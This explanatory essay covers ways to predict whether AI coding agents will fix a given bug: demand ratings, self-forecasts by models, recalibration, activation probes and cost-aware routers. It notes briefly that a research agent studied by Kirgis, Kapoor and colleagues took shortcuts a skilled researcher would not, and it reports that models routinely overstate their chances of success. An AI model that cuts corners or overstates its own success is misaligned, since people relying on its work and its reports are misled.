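A Rasch difficulty is a single number, and it depends on which agents were in the table. Zhou and colleagues instead rate each task on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026). Most of the scales describe something a solver needs, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Ratings run from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

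Two of the scales cover other reasons a task may be hard. Atypicality is high when a model is unlikely to have met something similar in training, and volume is high when a task combines many small pieces of work. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, and called the collection ADeLe (annotated demand levels). GPT-4o's ratings of a sample agreed well with the consensus of five people. They then ran 15 language models on all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher.

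The profiles can explain scores that otherwise look odd. One 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, have demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model answers 90.5% of them correctly. It answers only 13.3% correctly on the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad mathematics benchmark where demands reach 4 and 5. GPQA, a science benchmark, requires less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH, but the model does slightly worse on it because its questions require more specialist knowledge.

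Zhou and colleagues trained a separate random forest to predict each model's success, using the ratings as features. They compared these forests with two predictors that work directly from the text: a random forest using simple word embeddings and a language model fine-tuned to predict success.

| Average AUROC | New questions, familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
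| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings also gave well-calibrated probabilities, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on unseen benchmarks, where the fine-tuned model's error was 0.12.

Each of these predictors covers one model, so the baseline is 0.5. A score of 0.747 is therefore more impressive than a similar score from Ge and colleagues' pooled tests.

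But the 20 benchmarks differ widely in difficulty. GPT-4o scored 98.9% on a set of date calculations and 27.2% on a set of chemistry problems, so a predictor can get many pairs right just by detecting which question is about chemistry. The bugs in a backlog are much more alike, so the engineer should expect a lower figure.

Predictive accuracy also fell most for the models designed to reason at length. On unseen benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.826 for GPT-4o, down from 0.882 on familiar tasks, but 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, down from 0.853. They think accuracy drops on unseen benchmarks mainly because the questions aren't varied enough to cover the possible combinations of demands, but also because too few questions are hard enough to challenge the stronger models. The engineer's agent probably runs on a model much stronger than o1, so that shortage would be worse for her.

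All 15 systems were language models answering questions, and few of the benchmarks involved acting in a changing environment. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the demand ratings to predict the risk that a model will fail on a prompt before it responds. The closest thing to a test on agents is Ge and colleagues' rubric, which has similar scales for domain knowledge, logical reasoning and atypicality. In both studies, ratings predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than embeddings did. This makes sense if an embedding mostly records a task's topic, while a rating such as "needs multi-step reasoning" means roughly the same thing in any benchmark.

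### From an error in difficulty to an error in the forecast

If the ability of the engineer's agent equals the difficulty of her bug, its chance of success is 50%. If the predicted difficulty is one unit too low, she will forecast 73%, and if it is one unit too high, she will forecast 27%. The same error changes the forecast less when the true chance is near 0% or 100%. For example, when the true chance is 90%, she will forecast 96% if the predicted difficulty is one unit too low and 77% if it is one unit too high.

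An error of one unit is small by current standards. Krsteski and Meyer's predictor gave two Django tasks the same difficulty, slightly above average for SWE-bench Verified. Agents had succeeded on one in 9% of attempts and on the other in 72%. The pair isn't typical, because both tasks came from an audit of suspect tasks (a later section discusses what such errors reveal). But the figures for these tasks show how widely difficulties vary on SWE-bench Verified, where one standard deviation is about 2.5 Rasch units.

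This lets us roughly estimate how useful the rank correlations are to someone with one agent. The table is based on the assumptions that the agent solves half of all tasks, that difficulties and prediction errors are normally distributed, and that the rank correlation can be treated as an ordinary correlation.

| | Difficulty known exactly | Correlation 0.4 (familiar) | Correlation 0.225 (unseen) |
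|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in difficulty | 0 | 2.3 units | 2.4 units |
| Chance on a task predicted to be one standard deviation easier than average | 92% | 64% | 58% |
| Success rate on the fifth of tasks that look easiest | 96% | 69% | 60% |
| AUROC for this agent | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The standard deviation in the second row is for the predicted difficulties, which vary less than the true ones. The last two AUROCs are similar to the 0.598 and 0.616 that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues got from issue text and repository names. Ge and colleagues' ratings may do better on coding tasks, but their pooled scores don't show how much better for a single agent.

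The table also shows that the two-stage method can produce overconfident predictions. With a correlation of 0.4, a task predicted to be one standard deviation easier than average has a predicted difficulty one unit below the agent's ability. For that difference, the Rasch formula gives a 73% chance of success, but the agent would succeed on only about 64% of such tasks. The formula doesn't account for errors in the predicted difficulty, and averaging over the possible errors moves the chance towards 50%. AUROC, the main measure that Ge and colleagues used, doesn't measure this kind of overconfidence, but the engineer can correct it with Platt scaling once she has enough results of her own.

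If she has only a bug's description, she should start from her agent's base rate and adjust it by perhaps ten percentage points if the bug looks clearly easy or clearly hard. That is enough to decide which bugs in a long backlog to hand over first, but it is weak evidence about any single bug. She can do better by recording which bugs her agent fixes. After a few dozen results, she can start to check whether difficulty ratings of her bug reports predict which ones the agent fixes in her repository. Each further result makes her backlog more like a familiar benchmark.

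## Asking a model or a person for a forecast

The engineer can give a language model the bug report and the code and ask for the probability that her agent will fix the bug, instead of turning the report into ratings and fitting a regression. She should ask about the finished task rather than the individual steps. Hathidara points out that a long task usually has many valid routes, so whether a particular step is correct may have no clear answer.

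Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across four files. The forecaster had read-only access to the code and its history. The same model made the forecasts and did the coding, so each forecaster was predicting the work of a copy of itself that could also edit the code.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
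| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 95% interval for AUROC | 0.50 to 0.75 | not given | 0.49 to 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score of always forecasting the true rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

All three models were far too optimistic. Simply forecasting an agent's average success rate for every task would have earned a better Brier score than the forecasts of the model that had read the code. Two of the models ranked the tasks a little better than guessing, but the intervals are wide enough that even this is uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro forecast almost certain success for nearly every task, which left little room to separate easy tasks from hard ones.

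Asking several models doesn't help much if they are all overconfident. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Gemini's hundred forecasts averaged 99%, so at most two or three can have been below 50%. When the models agreed, then, they nearly always predicted success.

Forecasts made after the run, once the patch existed, ranked the tasks slightly worse than forecasts made before it. The AUROC was lower for every model, at 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, although the differences could be due to chance. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the run, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without a reference. After the run, a reviewer saw a tidy patch and gave 82%, but the patch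 failed.

### Correcting overconfidence

The engineer can use past results to correct a model's overconfidence, but not a poor ranking of which tasks are more likely to succeed. Suppose two models each forecast whether an agent will fix the same 20 bugs, giving ten of them a 90% chance and the other ten 70%. The agent then fixes six, though both sets of forecasts implied about 16.

| | Model A | Model B |
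|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed, of the ten given 90% | 5 | 3 |
| Bugs fixed, of the ten given 70% | 1 | 3 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Brier score of the original forecasts | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Both models forecast 80% on average, but the agent's actual success rate was 30%. Recalibration replaces each forecast with the actual success rate on bugs given that forecast. For model A, 90% becomes 50% and 70% becomes 10%. For model B, both become 30%, the agent's overall success rate. Both sets of forecasts are now perfectly calibrated on these bugs, but only model A's help the engineer choose which bugs to hand over.

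Real forecasts take many values, so Platt scaling uses a curve:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

For model A, the fit gives $a = 1.63$ and $b = -3.58$, so a new forecast of 80% becomes 21%. For model B, $a$ is zero, so every forecast becomes 30%.

If GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts for successes and failures follow normal curves of equal width, its AUROC of 0.62 implies that recalibration would give it a Brier score of about 0.22, barely better than the 0.23 from forecasting the base rate. Ranking tasks by forecast would still help somewhat with a long backlog, because the agent would fix about 49% of the tasks in the top fifth and 22% of those in the bottom fifth. The section on delegation covers Google's use of a model to screen bug reports.

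Sometimes changing the prompt only shifts the forecasts, which recalibration could also do. Kaddour and colleagues told some of their reviewers, which gave forecasts after the run, to look for bugs in the patch before giving a probability. With GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the forecasts by about the same amount for good patches (0.11) as for bad ones (0.12), so the ranking didn't improve. With Claude Opus 4.5, it lowered them by 0.08 for good patches and 0.16 for bad ones, and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with so few tasks that improvement might be luck.

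The engineer needs only a few results to remove most of the overconfidence. After 30 bugs, her estimate of the agent's success rate will have a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is small compared with the gaps of 35 to 77 points in the first table. She will need many more results to find out whether the forecasts rank her bugs better than chance.

### Do stronger models make better forecasts?

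Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found no general trend of more capable models being better at judging what they can do. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try the tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank the tasks better, but the more capable Llama and GPT models showed no such improvement.

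Barkan and colleagues had to turn reasoning off for models that can reason before answering, because these models could otherwise solve the task before giving their forecast. These models might forecast better if they could think about the task without solving it.

In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned $1 for each job it completed and lost $1 for each it failed, and the researchers chose jobs that it had an even chance of completing. Every model could see all its earlier results and had failed about half its jobs, but still forecast a success rate above 50% at the end. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

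Sonnet made money because it started declining the jobs it considered least promising, not because it had become better at ranking them. A model that accepts every job gets no benefit from its ranking. The engineer could use a model's forecasts in the same way, but she shouldn't expect a list of past failures to fix the model's overconfidence, and a fitted correction is more dependable.

Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a new forecast after every step while they worked on SWE-bench Verified. Only four ranked the tasks significantly better at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models with extra reasoning did no better than the others, even though the researchers could leave reasoning on in this experiment.

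### Tests of models from 2026

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to forecast their success on computer terminal tasks from the task descriptions alone. One was GLM-5.2, among the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, and the other two were small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model then tried every task 32 times, which gives a good estimate of its true success rate.

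| | Success rate, easier benchmark | Forecast too high by | Success rate, harder benchmark | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, but its Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21, worse than the 0.20 or lower it would have scored by forecasting 73% for every task. Some individual forecasts look sensible. On one task, GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once. But on another task, both forecast 88%, and GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times while Qwen3.5-9B never did.

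In the table, success rates were 10 to 24 points lower on the harder benchmark, but overconfidence was only two or three points higher. Recalibrating by subtracting the error measured on the easier benchmark would therefore have removed most of the error on the harder one. The two benchmarks contain similar kinds of work, though, and a correction may not carry over to a different kind. When Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to forecast its success on trivia, its probabilities were poor on arithmetic.

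Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on much harder work. In August 2026, the model listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. Instances of the model then worked on them for about three weeks, with web search and computation. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures because they had already been solved or had faulty wording. The model's forecasts for the other 87 implied about 54 solutions, but it found nine.

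| Forecast | Problems | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The probabilities were badly wrong, but the model solved a higher share of the problems it was more confident about. The AUROC was 0.714, which is about two standard deviations better than guessing, given nine successes and 78 failures. The evidence is weaker than that suggests because some problems were closely related. One argument settled two of them, and another settled three.

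Replacing each forecast with the success rate in its row would cut the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.083. Forecasting the overall rate of 10% for every problem would score 0.093. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from lowering the average forecast, and the ranking adds only about 0.01. Even that is an overestimate, because the correction is scored on the same nine successes used to make it.

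Some of the overconfidence may also come from how the model chose the problems. If it overestimates its chances on some problems and underestimates them on others, the problems with the highest forecasts will include more of the overestimates. The same thing will happen if the engineer asks for forecasts on her whole backlog and hands over the bugs with the highest ones. Recalibrating the forecasts before choosing would reduce this effect.

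In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, recent research papers on language processing and had them design small follow-up experiments. Each model set a threshold for the result and forecast whether the result would pass it. The forecasts of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too low on average, and those of the other four models were too high. Across all six models, the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base rate.

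These forecasts were about what experiments would find, and separate agents ran the experiments, so they don't show that Claude Opus 5.5 would be too modest about its own ability to fix a bug. But the study suggests that the forecaster needn't be the agent doing the work. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the experiment plans, forecast about as well as the model that had designed the experiments. Averaging the forecasts of copies of all six models gave a Brier score of 0.179, so asking several models can help when they don't all make the same mistake.

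Agents in *The Little Scientist* (2026) predicted the results of their own work, and most were too optimistic. Before testing an algorithm it had written, each agent gave a range for the score it expected. The actual score fell inside the range between 32% and 61% of the time, depending on the version of the scaffold. In four of the five versions, most of the scores outside the range fell below it. The agents' predictions did not improve over the course of a run, even as results came in.

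### Reading a forecast from a model's activations

A model may contain information about its chances of success that it doesn't give when asked. Each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it reads. Activation probes, like the one Bulut rebuilt, use these numbers to predict whether the model will succeed. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) use activations computed after the model has read a question but before it has written anything.

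To build one, the researchers first had the model answer many questions and marked each answer. They then fitted weights $w$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

matched the outcomes as closely as possible, where $h$ is the list of activations. They tried every layer and several token positions just before the answer, kept the combination that worked best on a validation set, and corrected the probabilities by Platt scaling. They compared the probe with two predictors that use only the text of the question: one based on how often each word appears, and one based on the number of words.

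| AUROC on mathematics questions | Success rate | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

In these tests, the Qwen models answered each question once, while the GPT-OSS results used the most common of five answers. The probe usually predicted success better than both text-based predictors, although question length alone did better for the smaller Qwen model. On programming problems, where success meant at least one correct solution in five attempts, the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.91.

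The probe's predictions get worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer, perhaps because success depends more on reasoning that happens after the probe takes its reading. The exact figures in the table are uncertain because Lugoloobi and colleagues averaged AUROCs over three sets of questions, one of which has only 30 questions, and the model got only two of those wrong at high reasoning. But on a much larger set of school-competition problems, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate also fell, from 0.58 at low reasoning to 0.40 at high reasoning.

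More complex probes gave mixed results. At high reasoning, a small neural network raised the AUROC in the table from 0.64 to 0.76, but on the school-competition problems its rank correlation was only 0.11.

Those problems also come with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes trained to predict these ratings from the model's activations had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, far higher than those of the probes trained to predict the model's own success. But the probes trained on the model's own results still predicted its failures better than the student ratings did.

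All of this concerns single answers to self-contained questions. When a coding agent starts on a bug, it hasn't yet opened most of the files that will affect whether it succeeds, so its activations at that point can't reflect their contents. The probe might work better after the agent has explored the code, but Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test agents or check whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming. The engineer would also need access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally provide for models they offer only as a service. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used their probes to choose between models, as the routers in the next section do.

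### Forecasts by people

The engineer could also rely on her own judgement or ask a colleague who knows the agent well. There is little evidence about how accurate such forecasts are. Barkan and colleagues did not compare their models' forecasts with human ones because collecting human forecasts for long coding tasks would have cost too much.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked it to write papers good enough for a leading conference. The original researchers then graded the results. Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, predicted what would happen.

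| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will the paper earn at least a weak accept? | Median chance 30% | No, both rejected |
| Will it contain findings that interest the original researchers? | Median chance 60% | Yes, minor ones |
| Will the agent take shortcuts a skilled researcher wouldn't? | 10 of 12 expected it | Yes |
| Will it get stuck in errors it can't resolve? | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
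| Will the paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 expected it | Yes, both were too long |

The coauthors, who study AI agents for a living, were mostly right about the quality of the research but underestimated how well the agent would handle the engineering. It fixed its own computing problems, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the researchers stepped in to repair only one fault in the scaffold. An engineer whose impressions come from an older agent could easily underestimate a newer one in the same way.

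Two papers are too few to show whether the 30% forecast was a good one. If each paper had a 30% chance of acceptance and the results were independent, both would be rejected 49% of the time. The forecast was also the median of coauthors' predictions that varied substantially, and the coauthors had little confidence in them. They knew the details of the scaffold but hadn't seen the research questions, so they could only forecast for the type of task. The engineer has more information because they can read the bug report and know the code.

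People often watch an agent do a few tasks and guess how it will do on others. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues studied how people use the answers they have seen a language model give to predict how it will do on other questions. But watching a model answer questions doesn't show how it handles a long task, where it can recover from an early mistake or get lost after a good start.

The engineer can test her own forecasts by writing down a probability of success before she hands over each bug, ideally before she sees the model's forecast. She can recalibrate her forecasts the same way as a model's. Once she has enough results, she can also check whether her forecasts or the model's rank her bugs better, and whether the average of the two does better than either.

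## Choosing between models with a learned router

If the engineer has several agents, she needs to decide which one should work on the bug. A router is a program that reads a request and chooses which model should handle it. Most routers combine a predictor, which estimates each model's chance of success on the request, with a rule that weighs those chances against cost.

### Trading success against cost

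A common rule gives each model $m$ the score

$$U_m = (1-\lambda)\,p_m - \lambda\,c_m$$

and picks the model with the highest score. Here $p_m$ is the predicted chance of success, $c_m$ is the model's cost as a fraction of the most expensive model's cost, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. At $\lambda = 0$ the router ignores cost, and at $\lambda = 1$ it always picks the cheapest model.

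Suppose a cheap agent costs 10 cents per bug and an expensive one costs $1, so their values of $c$ are 0.1 and 1. For a bug in date parsing, the predicted chance of success is 60% for the cheap agent and 80% for the expensive one.

| $\lambda$ | Cheap agent's score | Expensive agent's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Expensive |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.62 | Expensive |
| 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.35 | Cheap |
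| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.10 | Cheap |

The choice flips at $\lambda = 0.18$. For an intermittent crash, which the cheap agent has a 10% chance of fixing and the expensive one 50%, it flips at 0.31. A router with $\lambda = 0.25$ would give the date bug to the cheap agent and the crash to the expensive one. The choice depends on the difference between the agents' chances, not on how hard the bug is. If both agents had a 5% chance, the router would choose the cheap one at any $\lambda$ above zero, although the engineer might do better to run neither.

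It isn't obvious what value of $\lambda$ to use, but the engineer can work it out from what a correct fix is worth to her. Maximising $U$ is the same as maximising $Vp$ minus the cost in dollars, where $V$ is the value of a success:

$$V = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} \times \text{cost of the most expensive model}.$$

In this example, $\lambda = 0.25$ means that a correct fix is worth only $3. If she would pay $50 for one, $\lambda$ should be about 0.02, and both bugs should go to the expensive agent. On the date bug, that agent's 20-percentage-point higher chance of success is worth $10 and costs an extra 90 cents. Trading success for lower cost makes more sense for a company that handles millions of low-value requests.

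In *LLMRank*, Agrawal and Gupta (2025) trained a router at three settings of the cost weight and tested it on 5,193 questions from RouterBench, a collection of results from 11 models released by 2023.

| | Average quality | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Router, ignoring cost | 0.843 | $5.78 |
| Router, balanced | 0.794 | $1.41 |
| Router, favouring low cost | 0.743 | $0.83 |
| GPT-4, the best single model | 0.812 | $17.24 |
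| Oracle | 0.945 | $1.27 |

Even when it ignored price, the router cost a third as much as GPT-4 and scored slightly higher, because cheaper models were often just as good. The oracle picks the cheapest of the models that did best on each question, so it scores highest and costs less than most of the alternatives. Agrawal and Gupta removed the questions that no model solved, which raises all the quality scores.

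### How routers predict success

The simplest predictor uses nearest neighbours. It turns the request into an embedding, finds the past requests with the most similar embeddings, and uses each model's success rate on those requests as the forecast for that model. If the cheap model fixed 15 of the 25 most similar bugs and the expensive model fixed 20, the forecasts are 60% and 80%.

Other routers train a classifier, often a small neural network, to predict each model's success from the request's embedding. The LLMRank router combines embeddings with human-readable features, such as whether the request needs world knowledge and how ambiguous it is. These features help a person see why the router chose a model.

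Pairwise routers learn from comparisons between models instead of from successes and failures. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalized Routing*, had a language model judge pairs of models on the same request. Their router then learned a score $\beta$ for each model so that the chance of model $a$ beating model $b$ is

$$\frac{e^{\beta_a}}{e^{\beta_a} + \theta e^{\beta_b}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with an extra term $\theta$, greater than 1, that allows ties. If two models have equal scores and $\theta = 2$, each wins a third of the time and they tie the remaining third. Comparisons are useful for requests with no single right answer, such as writing an email. But the scores are only relative, so the engineer can't tell from them whether either agent is likely to fix her bug.

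Routers based on item response theory (IRT) estimate a request's difficulty and combine it with each model's ability to predict whether that model will succeed. A router built on the Rasch model, which gives each model a single ability, would choose a weaker model only to save money. Versions with several abilities per model can rank the models differently from one request to the next.

### The routing plateau

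Researchers usually report that their new router beats earlier ones, but studies differ in the models and questions they use. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods under the same conditions. Its five benchmarks consist mainly of questions with single answers, and the router chooses from between 9 and 112 models, depending on the benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy at $\lambda = 0$ |
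|---|---|
| Zooter, the best of the 21 | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 77.0% |
| Pairwise ranking (P2L) | 76.5% |
| Classifier (a small neural network) | 76.5% |
| Best IRT-based router | 73.6% |

The top five methods on each benchmark were within 0.22 percentage points of each other on average, and none of the differences that Lu and colleagues could test was statistically significant. Nearest neighbours came second overall, 0.06 points behind Zooter. The results were just as close when the rule included cost.

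All the methods fell well short of the oracle, which picks a model that answered correctly whenever there is one. Depending on the benchmark, the best router was 10.6 to 29.4 points below it.

Lu and colleagues think this is because routers mostly learn which models are better overall, not which model suits a particular request. The clearest evidence comes from hard requests, which they defined on their own benchmark of nine models as those that at most three models answered correctly. When at least one model answered a hard request correctly, the nearest-neighbour router chose such a model only 34% of the time, while choosing at random would succeed up to a third of the time. Hard requests made up 14% of this benchmark but accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

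The routers also used each model about as often on hard requests as on all requests. They strongly favoured the best model overall, although the correct answers to hard requests were spread more evenly among the models.

Another measure is how often the router gives the higher score to the correct model when one model in a pair answered a request correctly and the other didn't. On the nine-model benchmark, the routers got between 64% and 67% of these pairs right. Guessing would get 50%, but some of the improvement must come from favoring models that are better overall.

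Routers with similar accuracy can make different choices. On one benchmark, some pairs of leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of requests but had almost the same accuracy, because the requests that only one router got right were split about evenly between the two.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether better training would help, using eight routers and increasing the training data from about 23,000 requests to 302,000.

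| Change | Average gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Larger model for computing embeddings | 0.13 |
| Training that model for routing | 0.42 |
| More than ten times as much data | 0.47 |
| All three | 1.24 |

With all three changes, the routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle on average. Nearest neighbours matched their average accuracy using only the extra data and the larger embedding model.

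The engineer should therefore start by comparing her agents' average success rates and costs. If she has enough past results to try routing, nearest neighbours is a sensible first method. She should compare it with always using her best agent, since a router that has learned only which agent is best overall will do no better.

### Why no router can match the oracle

The oracle chooses after seeing which models succeeded, so it benefits from luck that no router could predict. Suppose nine models guess at random and independently on questions with four options. At least one of them will be right 92% of the time, so the oracle scores 92%, while a router scores 25% whichever model it picks.

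To see how much luck contributed to the gap on their nine-model benchmark, Lu and colleagues had each model answer each question ten times and counted it as correct if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from lasting differences between the models, although the text of a request may not contain enough information to predict them.

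This test also slightly overstates the oracle's performance, because it counts a model that is right six times in ten as always right. A fairer upper bound would be a router that is given each model's exact success probability and picks the model with the highest. If two agents each have an independent 70% chance of fixing a bug, this ideal router succeeds 70% of the time and the oracle 91%.

Luck probably matters more for coding agents, which often get different results when they repeat a task. An oracle built from one run per agent would count many lucky successes, so a large gap between a router and this oracle may be a poor measure of how much a better router could gain.

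### Letting a cheap agent start the work

All the routers so far choose a model before any work begins. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Router*, instead let a cheap agent explore the code first:

1. The cheap agent works on the issue for a few turns, usually reading files and looking for the fault.
2. A separate 7-billion-parameter model reads the issue and the partial run, and predicts whether the cheap agent will succeed.
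3. If the prediction is above a threshold, the cheap agent continues. Otherwise, an expensive agent starts again from the original issue.

The expensive agent doesn't see the partial run because the cheap agent's mistakes might mislead it.

Son and colleagues argue that the text of an issue leaves an error that no text-only router can remove. Similar bug reports can describe a typing mistake or a problem that requires changes in several modules. Suppose half of the reports that look alike are of each kind, with these chances of success:

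| | Typing mistake | Large change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap agent | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Expensive agent | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Suppose also that the expensive agent's extra cost is worth 30 percentage points of success. A router given only the text should always choose the cheap agent, because the expensive agent's average gain of 25 points doesn't cover its extra cost. If a few turns of exploration reveal the kind of bug, the router can use the expensive agent only for large changes, where it raises the success rate by 50 points. The average value then rises from 50 points to 60, before subtracting the cost of exploring.

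Son and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $Z$ be what the router knows, and let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be the values of using the cheap and expensive agents after subtracting their costs. An ideal router achieves

$$V(Z) = E\big[\max\{E[U_1 \mid Z],\, E[U_2 \mid Z]\}\big].$$

Adding the partial run to the issue in $Z$ can't lower this value, because the router can ignore the extra information. But the proof doesn't account for the resources used in exploration, and it assumes that the router has the exact expected values. A trained predictor could do worse with the partial run than without it.

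### What SWE-Router gained

Exploration is cheap compared with using the expensive model. The costs below come from running each model on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| | Issues fixed | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 3 cents |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.4% | 5 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 70.4% | 78 cents |

Using Gemini instead of DeepSeek for every issue fixes 40 more issues and costs $369 more, or about $9 per extra fix. A router that picked out the issues that need Gemini could get those fixes for much less.

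Son and colleagues tested this on 100 of the issues after using the other 400 in training. They varied the threshold and plotted the share of issues fixed against the cost. Their measure, Route-AUC, is the area under this curve, scaled so that using only the cheap model is at (0, 0) and using only Gemini is at (1, 1). A score of 0.5 seems a better baseline for mixing the two models without skill than the zero they give, because a straight line between those points has an area of 0.5, and text-only routers with AUROCs near 0.5 scored close to that.

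| | GPT-5-mini first: AUROC | Route-AUC | DeepSeek first: AUROC | Route-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score using text embeddings | 0.567 | 0.565 | 0.526 | 0.476 |
| SWE-Router, issue text only | 0.613 | 0.549 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| SWE-Router after one turn | 0.597 | 0.702 | 0.597 | 0.768 |
| SWE-Router after two turns | 0.594 | 0.703 | 0.605 | 0.780 |
| SWE-Router after four turns | 0.617 | 0.709 | 0.596 | 0.718 |

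Route-AUC rose clearly once the router could read part of the run. At some thresholds, combining the cheap models with Gemini fixed more issues than Gemini alone, because the cheap models solved some that Gemini didn't.

These gains may be smaller than they look. If the 100 test issues resemble the full set, Gemini fixes only about eight more of them than DeepSeek, so one extra fix raises the scaled curve by 0.125. The improvement from 0.627 to 0.780 is therefore little more than one issue, averaged over the range of costs. With GPT-5-mini, the gain over the best text-only router is about two issues.

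The results were also weaker on bugs planted in repositories held out from the training data. With DeepSeek, Route-AUC was 0.555 using only the issue and between 0.547 and 0.571 with a partial run. With GPT-5-mini, using a partial run lowered it from 0.626 to between 0.482 and 0.547. The engineer's repository would be new to the router too, so the larger gains from SWE-bench Verified may not carry over.

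### Can a few turns reveal anything useful?

A router such as SWE-Router mainly needs to compare tasks. The finding that early monitors can barely tell which runs will fail came from comparing runs by the same agent on the same task, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with SWE-Router's approach.

The first few turns of a run could show that a bug affects six modules, which would lower the cheap agent's estimated chance of fixing it from 50% to 10%. Another run on the same bug would probably show the same thing. Escalating both runs would be right, even though the router couldn't predict which, if either, would have succeeded. A partial run can therefore reveal how hard the task is without revealing whether that particular run will succeed.

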